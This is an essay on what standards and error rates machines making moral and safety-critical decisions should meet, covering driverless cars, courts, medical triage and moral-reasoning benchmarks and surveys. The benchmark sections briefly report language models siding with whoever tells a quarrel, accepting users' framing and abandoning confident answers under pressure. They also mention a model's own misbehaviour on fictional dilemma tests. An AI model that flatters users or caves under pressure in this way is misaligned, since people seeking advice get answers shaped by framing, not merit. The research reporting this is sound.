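Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars until the cars are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once the cars pose less risk to other road users than people do. They reason that the public accepts the danger of ordinary driving because people need to get around, but does not accept drunk driving, which adds danger for no good reason. When a safer machine is available, a sober driver also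 adds danger for no good reason. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, reach a similar conclusion and compare it with the case for compulsory vaccination.

"Safer than human drivers" usually means safer than the average driver. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan point out in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021) that an extremely safe driver gains no safety by switching to a car only 10% better than average. Forcing that driver to switch could even put pedestrians at greater risk. A ban on all human driving would require machines that are safer than the best drivers, or nearly so. Sparrow and Howard expect such machines eventually.

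### What people get wrong

The human benchmark can be low in moral matters too. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some of the patients more than others. Hospital ethics committees have more time, but their members can rarely review everything carefully and are prone to groupthink.

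Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say the common causes of bad moral judgment are ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias, including favouritism towards friends and family. Most people already accept that these are faults, because they complain about them in their opponents. A well-designed program would not forget a patient's file or get tired. The pair therefore propose surveying people about which features of patients should matter, and training a program to predict what people would decide if they were informed, rational and impartial.

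A real program may fall well short of this. Susienka notes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a larger training set doesn't remove a widespread prejudice, because the larger set contains it too. The comparative argument needs measured error rates for both an actual machine and actual people, so showing that people are often biased at 3 a.m. isn't enough.

### The price of waiting for nearly perfect cars

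In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, quantified the comparative argument for driverless cars. Their model calculates annual road deaths with and without driverless cars, based on the user's assumptions about how much people will drive, how much safer ordinary cars will become, when driverless cars will arrive and how fast they will spread, whether they will make people travel more, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) stress that the model doesn't predict any of these inputs.

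The core of the calculation is simple if the amount of driving stays the same. Let D be the yearly deaths without driverless cars, s the share of miles they drive, and g how much safer they are than people. Then

lives saved per year = D × s × g

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars drove 80% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 3,000 lives a year. If they were 90% safer, they would save about 27,000.

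Kalra and Groves compared three policies, which allow the cars on sale once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to the passages in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in every condition in the long term. In many cases the long-term difference was more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives this pair of scenarios, out of 500:

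| | Allowed when 10% safer | Allowed when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | by 2035 | by 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars improve faster because they learn from the miles they drive. But in this example the strict policy delays nearly perfect cars by only about five years, so the 20-year head start in replacing human drivers must account for much of the difference. If developers could improve the cars just as fast without putting many on the road, the two policies could lead to similar numbers of deaths, though Kalra and Groves found such conditions implausible.

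The model leaves out some important dangers. According to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, it doesn't consider what would happen if terrorists hacked the cars. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, which might cost the most lives of all. She thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and says this had no influence on the work.)

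The model also dates from before driverless taxis ran at scale, and in it consumers buy the cars from 2020, which didn't happen. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describes an industry made up mainly of company fleets that carry passengers or freight. A company can start a fleet in one city, learn from it and withdraw it if it does badly, so the choice is less stark than selling cars to everyone in 2020 or to nobody until 2040. The general lesson about delay still holds, because people go on dying in ordinary crashes while regulators wait, but the figure of half a million lives depends on assumptions that have already proved wrong.

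### Objections that better machines could meet

One reason to hold machines to a higher standard is that a flaw in a program affects everyone who uses it, whereas a flaw in a judge affects one courtroom. Suppose 1,000 judges each decide one case a day, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. They make an average of 50 wrong decisions a day. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so most days are close to 50. Over ten years, or about 2,500 working days, the worst day would have about 75 wrong decisions.

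Suppose 1,000 copies of one program replace the judges. On 99 days out of 100, the program gets about 40 cases wrong. On the other day, after a faulty update, it gets all 1,000 wrong. Over 100 days that comes to about 5,000 errors, or 5% of cases, the same as for the judges. The program does better than the judges almost every day, but it makes 13 times as many errors on its worst day as they do on theirs.

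Errors don't have to coincide completely for this to matter. If any two decisions have a correlation of ρ between their errors, the standard deviation for n decisions with error rate p is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

With ρ at only 0.01, it rises from about 7 to about 23.

This could matter even if the total number of wrongly judged people stays the same, because courts of appeal might cope with 75 bad decisions in a day but be overwhelmed by 1,000. Second opinions also stop working when they come from the same program. If 50 wrongly convicted people appeal to a second independent judge who errs 5% of the time, two or three of them stay convicted, but all 50 probably do if they appeal to another copy of the program with the same evidence.

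Real judges' errors aren't independent either, since judges share laws, training and often prejudices. A shared flaw is also easier to repair in a program, because one correction reaches every copy, while 1,000 judges would take much longer to retrain. The courts could try each update in a few places first, or use several different programs. But a lower average error rate wouldn't be enough on its own, because a program that errs in 3% of cases could still get 1,000 wrong at once. That danger is a good reason to limit how fast a system spreads and to consider how many errors it could make at one time.

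Another objection is that machines may harm different people than humans do. Imagine that human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 30 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 20%, but pedestrians, who may never ride in the cars, would be worse off.

Airbags are a real precedent for accepting some of this. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags killed 320 people up to the start of 2009 and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017. Some of the people killed by airbags might have survived without them. Most people would still choose to have airbags, since they are far more likely to be saved than killed. A pedestrian in the imaginary city can't reason this way, because the new cars raise the risk for pedestrians as a group. It seems fair to require that a machine lower total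 harm without making any identifiable group much worse off. This is stricter than requiring it to beat the average, but a better machine could meet the standard. Engineers also made early airbags safer by redesigning them.

People may also object that a company imposes the risk for profit. A pedestrian never agreed to be part of a test of driverless cars and gets none of the revenue. Sparrow and Howard think people have only a weak right to endanger others who haven't consented, though they admit that drivers do it daily. Taxi and haulage firms already do it for money. If the machine is safer than the driver it replaces, the pedestrian's risk goes down, and it is hard to see why the company's profit should make the replacement wrong.

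The objection is stronger when nobody yet knows whether the machine is safer. The company has a financial reason to be optimistic, while other people suffer the harm if it is wrong. Kalra conceded in 2017 that there was no accepted way to show that a car had reached a given level of safety before it was in wide use. Scanlon and colleagues call for developers to publish mileage and crash data and for independent researchers to check the results. Outside checks matter for their own figures too, because their employer profits from public trust. Better evidence would answer most of this objection, although some people will still think that the public should share in the gains or have a say in whether the tests happen.

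### Whether a machine must explain more than a person does

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg worry that some programs can predict which acts people will judge wrong without providing reasons a human would recognize. They argue that when lives are at stake, people deserve to know why an AI decided against them. But people's own explanations are often poor, and a patient passed over for a kidney can't inspect the surgeon's brain to find out why.

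John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of algorithms were applying a double standard. Human decisions are opaque too, and people justify them by giving reasons, such as their beliefs and goals. Zerilli and colleagues thought algorithmic decisions should be justified in the same way, and that requiring a full account of an algorithm's inner workings would be too strict. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes right, including in automated transport.

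Driverless cars show why Günther and Kasirzadeh may be right. After a crash, engineers need to find the fault in the mechanism, because every other car in the fleet may have it. Reasons alone might not help them find it. For example, ChatGPT Health's fluent explanations would not have revealed what switched off its suicide banner. But a patient who wants to challenge a decision mainly needs to know which facts counted against them, and for that purpose a person and a machine could reasonably face the same standard.

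### Objections that accuracy cannot meet

Some objections, such as that a machine can't take responsibility for its decisions, would remain even if the machine always agreed with the best human judge. These objections support keeping a person in charge of certain decisions, but they don't justify demanding a lower error rate, because a machine that errs once in a million cases is no more able to take responsibility than one that errs once in 20.

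Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine can't answer even for what it tells people. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that asserting something means committing oneself to defend it and act on it. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grasp that this means getting out, so the child has said the words without really making the claim. Sparrow and Flenady think machines are always in a similar position, since nobody can hold them responsible for being wrong. They conclude that a machine's output is a reason to believe or do something only if a person accepts responsibility for it.

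This claim seems too strong at first, because a smoke alarm gives people an excellent reason to leave a building. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that the alarm's makers and inspectors vouch for it. If so, a triage program would need some person or organization to vouch for it in the same way. That is possible, but whether it would always avoid a responsibility gap is a separate dispute.

Susienka's objection is harder to satisfy. She argues that people facing a life-changing decision are owed "recognition respect", a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect due to someone simply as a person. A judge who sends someone to prison for life, or a doctor who chooses a treatment, should grasp what the decision means for that particular person and take it on as their own. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. She thinks an AI can't do it, because it isn't self-conscious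 and doesn't share human vulnerability. Even if an AI treated every defendant identically, each would still lack a judge who saw them as an equal. She adds that people who hand over such decisions may lose the habit of asking whether the laws and punishments are right.

Her argument concerns people with special duties to one another, such as doctors and patients. She sensibly excludes driverless cars, since people don't expect recognition from a driver in the half-second before a crash.

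She overstates one supporting point when she objects that a machine judges people by statistics about others and that probability gives no information about an individual case. A doctor who recommends an operation also relies on how similar patients have fared, and would be reckless not to. The injustice of convicting one of the 25 prisoners in the yard shows only that statistics are sometimes the wrong basis for a decision.

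A human decision-maker doesn't guarantee recognition either, since a tired judge with a long list of cases may barely look at the defendant. Susienka can reply that the judge at least could do better, whereas the machine could not. That is true, but the argument also depends on how much that possibility is worth. In the example at the start, insisting on human judges means that 20 more innocent people lose their freedom in every 1,000 cases, and some of them would surely give up recognition to go home.

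Susienka accepts that a society might reasonably choose AI in some cases, for instance to avoid long delays, and that people with reason to fear biased judges might prefer a machine. She wants the public to decide where a right to a human decision should apply. She is less hopeful about letting a machine recommend and a person approve, because she expects people to go along with the machine. The Dutch triage nurses are a partial counterexample, since they sometimes overruled the program, but they were speaking to the callers themselves, and an official who sees only a score may behave differently.

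Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, denies that machines can have any moral authority. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam stops treatment, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethics experts would say, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Adam's behaviour seems shallow, Sparrow argues, while it is sensible for Brian to use an app to work out mortgage payments and for Charles to follow a mechanic's advice about his car.

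Sparrow explains the difference by saying that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him, but any remorse about the father's death will be Adam's, whoever advised him. People also take moral advice seriously when it comes from someone whose life shows that they understand it, while the same words on a tea towel are banal. A machine has no such life and can't feel remorse, so in Sparrow's view it can be neither wise nor foolish, and the people who design and use it make all the moral decisions.

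In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changes the story. Her Adam is paralysed by distress and running out of time, and his AI, Hal, has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Hal bases its advice on Adam's values and his father's, and Adam accepts that the decision is still his. This seems much less shallow. Gogoshin adds that someone might read a message on a tea towel, think it over and rightly take it to heart. She also suggests that a machine might detect what matters morally, and act on it, without feeling remorse. Her story makes a good case for machines as advisers, but it does not refute Sparrow's main point about responsibility. Sparrow grants that machines can do better or worse at the goals people set them, so even if he is right, a hospital could use an accurate triage program as long as its staff were accountable for using it.

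van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, would prefer that engineers stop trying to build moral machines and build safe ones. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors, and nobody uses a chainsaw in a nursery. None of these precautions requires the device to reason about ethics. They also distinguish working in a morally serious setting from having a moral role there. A therapy dog in a care home needs training so that it doesn't hurt anyone, but nobody asks it to think about right and wrong. Similarly, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and alerts the operator, who decides what to do. If a machine is too unpredictable to be safe in some setting, they would restrict where people use it.

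This works well when designers can settle the moral question beforehand. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) describe a machine that estimates patients' blood sugar from video and offers insulin when it reaches a fixed level. Estimating the blood sugar is difficult, but the moral part is trivial because someone has already chosen the level. They contrast this machine with a care robot that has to work out when protecting a patient's health justifies overriding the patient's wishes about medicine. The robot might behave more acceptably if it could reason about ethics, in the modest sense of processing information to solve a moral problem. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would presumably leave that decision to a nurse, which is reasonable where there are enough nurses.

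## Tests: how well machines judge moral questions

Before letting a care robot decide when a patient's health outweighs the patient's wishes, a hospital would want to know how well the robot judges such cases. This is hard to test because there is no agreed list of right answers, so researchers compare a machine's answers with most people's views, an expert's view, the requirements of a written code, or the machine's own answers when they ask the question differently.

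### Marking answers without an answer key

Suppose a care worker asks a program whether it is wrong to tell a woman with dementia that her late husband is at work, when the truth would only distress her again. The program answers that it is acceptable. On a test scored by majority opinion, it gets a point if 70 of 100 people agree. It might lose that point if an ethicist with strict views on honesty marked the answer, or if the test used a professional code that forbids deceiving patients. If the program changes its answer when the care worker rephrases the question, it fails a consistency test, whichever answer is right.

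Agreement with the majority is the easiest to score. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses the share of items on which a model gives the same label as most human annotators. Like overall accuracy in triage, that share can flatter a program that always gives the commonest answer. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

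A program might match the majority on 88% of the items and, like the majority, answer "wrong" 80% of the time. Chance would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% agreement, so the program's kappa is (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. A program that always answered "wrong" would match the majority on 80% of the items but have a kappa of zero. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa measures whether the majority is right, or whether the program would give the same reasons as the majority. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* also compares reasons, but it doesn't count a difference in reasons as a moral error.

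Experts disagree too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it would resemble the person who trained it. Anyone can check a written code of ethics, but its rules can conflict or fail to cover the case at hand. A consistency test needs no outside authority, but a program could pass it by condemning everything.

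### Delphi and the opinion of the crowd

The best-known attempt to teach a machine majority opinion was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in the United States put online in October 2021. Users typed in an action and got a short verdict, such as "it's rude". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Most of the judgments came from educated white Americans doing paid tasks online.

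Delphi handled some changes of context correctly. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. On situations that were not in its training data, it matched the crowd's labels 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on the same collection of judgments, while GPT-4 was given no examples. When Jiang and colleagues put examples in the prompt of the older GPT-3, its score rose from 60.2% to 82.8%, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from having learned how this crowd labels things.

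The public soon found absurd answers from Delphi. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus reported that Delphi rated telling a Christian that God does not exist as "okay" but telling a Muslim the same as "wrong".

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights from the Declaration with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when the people were described by wealth or class. It rejected only 0.2% when "have" was replaced with "should have". Jiang and colleagues think Delphi had learned what people aspire to as well as how the world is. That is plausible, since someone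 could read the first version as a claim about the rights poor people have in practice. But few users would guess that adding "should" might change the verdict.

Every mistake also counts equally in the 92.8% accuracy figure. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi sometimes erred where people rarely would, and they give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of a difficult query. A wrong answer to that query would lower the score no more than a wrong answer about which shirt to wear to a funeral.

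*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that a system built by averaging people's judgments can only approximate the morality of the population it learned from. Delphi's makers largely accept this. They present Delphi as a description of what some Americans think and suggest combining such descriptions with explicit principles of justice.

### When people prefer the machine's reasoning

Later studies asked people to compare a language model's moral reasoning with a human's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers from a class of 68 undergraduates. Participants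 rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous, though no more compassionate, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They also agreed with GPT-4's passages modestly more often, favoring them in about two more of the ten pairs, on average, than they favored the students'.

When participants learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80.1% of them identified the computer's passage more than half the time. GPT-4's passages were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324 for the others. The title of a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the ratings to style. The cases were also easy ones, such as armed robbery, which almost everybody thinks is wrong, so the test compared explanations much more than verdicts.

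Danica Dillion and colleagues used harder cases in a 2025 study. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 Americans first rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations slightly above those of other participants. Then 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. GPT-4o used more moral and positive words, which may explain part of its lead.

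Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with some of these problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, and used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper had published after the model was released. Participants who saw both answers, without knowing their sources, preferred GPT-4's in 57% of choices. Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics did so in 55.5%, but only 11 of them made these comparisons, so their preference could easily be due to chance. Other participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, and scored the two sources about equally.

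These results show that GPT-4 could write moral advice that people like as much as a respected ethicist's, but not that the advice was right. A reader can tell whether advice is clear, kind and relevant, but would need to know the answer already to check whether it is correct.

Models can also give persuasive advice for bad reasons. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models favoured inaction more strongly than people do and, unlike people, leaned towards one particular word, "yes" or "no". A woman who asks whether she should leave her husband might therefore get different advice from one who asks whether she should stay, and both answers might sound wise. Maier, one of the researchers, warned against relying uncritically on such advice, however compelling it seems.

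### Scores on a harder benchmark

MoReBench, a test that Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, grades a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. For each dilemma, philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover, and another language model checks the answer against that list. Strong models typically scored between 60% and 75%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the models' low scores were largely due to the marking. When three leading models wrote their own lists for 100 dilemmas, the lists contained 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. After two language models rewrote and checked those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 91.8.

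Looser criteria are easier to meet, so scores were likely to rise whatever the models' abilities. Zhu and Lazar can fairly reply that the original criteria were stricter than their authors intended. But on the revised test, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and the far larger GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The two may reason about morality almost equally well, but it seems more likely that the test no longer separates good reasoning from adequate reasoning. Mentioning that a lie would protect someone's feelings is much easier than deciding how much that should count, and Zhu and Lazar accept that the method can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the analysis. There is also no human benchmark, because nobody asked people to write the same analyses.

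### The same quarrel told differently

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested consistency with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. They had one language model rewrite the posts without changing the underlying conflict, and four others judge them. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. This is within the normal range, since the models disagreed with themselves in 4% to 13% of cases when they saw an identical post again. Telling the story from a different point of view, for instance in the third person, flipped 24.3%.

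How the question was asked mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three arrangements, which differed in, for example, whether the explanation came before the verdict and whether the model got any instructions. A model reached the same verdict under all three only 35.7% of the time. Some of the inconsistency may be noise, because they had to sort free-form replies into five categories, and two human annotators agreed on the category for only 66.1% of a sample. Still, the triage tests also showed that the answer format can determine the result.

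Those four models are old, and newer ones handle simple rewording well. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), paraphrasing clinical dilemmas changed fewer than 9% of decisions by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was statistically no different from asking the same question again. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that five model families kept their verdict in at least nine in ten paraphrased pairs. Neither result shows whether the newer models would be as consistent if the other party to a quarrel told the story.

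Training a model to argue consistently doesn't necessarily stop it from siding with whoever tells the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a model trained this way kept its verdicts when the material was reordered. But when each side of the same conflict told its story, the model agreed with both in 44.0% of cases, barely down from 45.3% before training. It also became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing of events.

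Moral verdicts can reasonably change with the circumstances. Many people who would not smuggle medicine for a stranger would do it for their own child. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, surveyed 132 people and found them about 12 percentage points more willing to break a moral rule when the person affected was close to them. Most of the 22 models they tested shifted in the same direction, but responded most strongly when the text stated the benefits of breaking the rule. A fair consistency test has to change only details that shouldn't matter, and people may disagree about which details those are.

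### Confidence and disagreement

The threshold rule for weighing mistakes requires a machine to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a program judges 100 dilemmas and researchers mark its answers against majority opinion.

| Program's confidence | Answers | Answers matching the majority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 10 points |
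| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points. The program is overconfident only in the answers it is most sure of. If it gave 75% confidence every time, the gap would be zero, because it is right in 75 of the 100 cases. But its confidence would then be useless for deciding which dilemmas to pass to a person.

Moral questions add a complication because people often disagree about them. If 60% of people consider each of ten lies wrong, and a program calls each one wrong with 95% confidence, it matches the majority every time and is slightly underconfident by that standard. Compared with the share of people who agree, it is 35 points overconfident. The second comparison is probably more useful to someone seeking advice, since it shows when the program's confidence obscures a real dispute.

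Models do seem to hide disputes. Sauter and Schirmer used dilemmas from a set designed to be highly ambiguous, and ran each one 60 times per model. Newer models from most companies tended to choose the rule-breaking option less than a quarter of the time, whereas earlier research had found models closer to an even split. On 20 dilemmas that people also judged, Sauter and Schirmer sorted the answers into keeping the rule, breaking it, or too close to call. The best match with people, by GPT-4o-mini, was 65%. (Repeated runs are an indirect measure. A model asked how sure it is might give a different figure.)

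*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared language models' choices with people's in dilemmas about driverless cars. Being a pedestrian instead of a passenger raised someone's chance of being spared by about 10 percentage points when people chose, and by more than 50 when most GPT-4o models did. But age affected the same models' choices less than it affected people's.

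High confidence doesn't make a verdict stable either. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) pressured models to change their answers. Even when their confidence was above 0.9, models gave in 41.2% of the time on moral questions and 19.3% of the time on factual ones, though this comparison rests on only a few models. Asking the same question several times may be a better guide to stability. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewriting a case tended to flip a model's verdict when the model had also given inconsistent verdicts on repeated runs, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71.

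### Whether moral training carries over

Good answers to test questions matter little if a model behaves differently elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older versions of the company's model, Claude, to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though advising others is quite a different task from acting well. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

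Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the score on that test but did not improve results in separate audits. A high score on a moral benchmark can therefore mean no more than that a model has practised similar questions. The better results may also be exceptions. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

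### Judging what the machine does

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that philosophers' older criteria for moral machines suit programs that follow explicit rules. Language models produce varied answers by design, and nobody can work out their reasons by inspecting billions of parameters. Strict predictability would also make them too rigid for cases where values conflict. He proposes ten functional criteria, which concern what a system does. They include sensitivity to context, resistance to manipulation, openness to correction, acknowledgment that a question is contested, and "moral concordance", meaning that the system's answers stay within the range that people could reasonably defend.

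A program could satisfy moral concordance even if its answers sometimes favored the comforting lie to the woman with dementia and sometimes opposed it, since thoughtful people defend both answers. A program whose answer to the man with asthma was always to wait would fail, despite being perfectly predictable.

Critics may call this moral fakery, because the machine only imitates a good person. Brophy accepts the comparison with an actor playing a virtuous character, if the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He adds that people, too, often invent their reasons after deciding. This is a good answer for anyone who mainly cares how a machine treats people, but it depends heavily on the machine being reliable. If a verdict changes when someone else tells the story, moral concordance may not be enough, because two people with the same case could get opposite answers, each defensible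 on its own.

Brophy also accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", an explanation that justifies a decision well even if it played no part in producing it. Such an explanation may help a user judge the advice, but an engineer can't use it to predict where the system will fail next. He suggests testing systems with expert panels, deliberate attacks and checks on how quickly they respond to correction, and concedes that ways of measuring his criteria are still at an early stage. He sets no pass mark, so a hospital using his list would still have to decide how many indefensible answers in a thousand are too many.

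## Surveys: what error rates people say they would accept

A hospital that needs a pass mark for a triage program could ask doctors and patients for their acceptable error rate, meaning the highest share of wrong decisions they would tolerate. In 2025, Arvidsson and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, all chosen at random. It described three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It gave the number of mistakes people currently make on each task and asked respondents to write down how many they would allow an AI.

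### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

Both groups wanted the AI to beat people at all three tasks. Their answers for chest pain were:

| | Nurse now | Physicians' minimum for AI | Public's minimum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of 100 emergencies, referred | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Of 100 other patients, needlessly referred | 66 | 50 | 50 |

If 141 of every 1,000 callers have an emergency, as in the Dutch clinics, a nurse with these error rates misses about 23 of them and needlessly refers about 567 people. The physicians' standard allows about 7 missed emergencies and 430 needless referrals.

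About 45% of the physicians (roughly 225 people) and 31% of the public (roughly 155) replied. The random samples are an improvement on the online panels that earlier surveys often used, but people who return a questionnaire about medical AI may have stronger views than those who don't. The public's figure of 100 is presumably a median, which would mean that at least half of the respondents refused to allow a miss. It could be a mean only if all of them had refused.

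The survey can't show whether people hold AI to a stricter standard than nurses, because Arvidsson and colleagues compared what people would accept from an AI with what nurses actually achieve. They didn't ask how many emergencies a nurse should be allowed to miss, and respondents may think that 16 in 100 is too many for anyone. Doctors set high standards for themselves. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a survey of Dutch family doctors, most would accept missing 0.1 to 1.0% of heart attacks and related emergencies, while the estimated rate at the time was 0.5 to 5.0%.

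To find a double standard, a survey has to ask the same question about people and machines. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) did so at a hospital in Copenhagen, in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* Their radiology department had begun using a program that looks for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, and it got the first patient wrong. The team had spent almost a year planning the system, but nobody had decided how often it was allowed to be wrong, and team members were surprised by how sceptical they became.

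At a morning meeting, researchers asked radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators what error rate they would accept from people reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then what rate they would accept from AI. The average answers from 44 staff were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. Earlier research had found that people disagreed with experts on 10 to 14% of such X-rays, and the AI program on 13%. The staff would therefore accept roughly the error rate people already had, but the program would have to make about half as many errors to meet their limit for AI.

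This was an informal phone poll in one department. The team also left out one person, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, which still shows more tolerance for people's errors, but by a smaller margin. Everyone answered about people first, which may have prompted some to give a different number for AI. The answers for AI also varied so much (standard deviation 8.8 points) that the department hardly had a shared threshold.

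Lenskjold and colleagues suspect that staff forgive one another because they know and like one another, which leaves the AI as "the asocial guy in the room". They also mention a better reason to be strict with the AI. A new radiographer who makes mistakes will probably improve, but regulators usually approve medical programs in a fixed form, so this one would keep making the same mistakes.

Patients gave similar reasons in interviews reported in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024). The 16 women had come for breast screening at a Stockholm hospital where an AI was reading mammograms alongside radiologists. They were much more tolerant of a cancer missed by a radiologist than of one missed by the AI, because they saw making mistakes as human. Most expected technology in health care to make no mistakes at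 all, and one said that "it should be a hundred percent". A few said that neither people nor AI could be right every time.

Sixteen interviews are too few to establish what error rate people would accept, and the interviewer had asked directly whether a miss by a doctor would be different from a miss by the AI. But the women's reasons are useful. "To err is human" is a reason to forgive a radiologist, but it doesn't explain why a screening programme should tolerate more missed cancers from radiologists, since a woman with a missed tumour is in the same danger either way. Two of the women made a stronger argument, that a fault in the AI could repeat itself across many patients, whereas one radiologist having a bad day would miss only a few cancers. Such correlated errors do justify some extra caution.

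When the interviewer explained that catching more cancers would mean more false alarms, the women clearly preferred false alarms to missed cancers. They all wanted a radiologist to stay involved, but many would accept the AI if it found more cancers.

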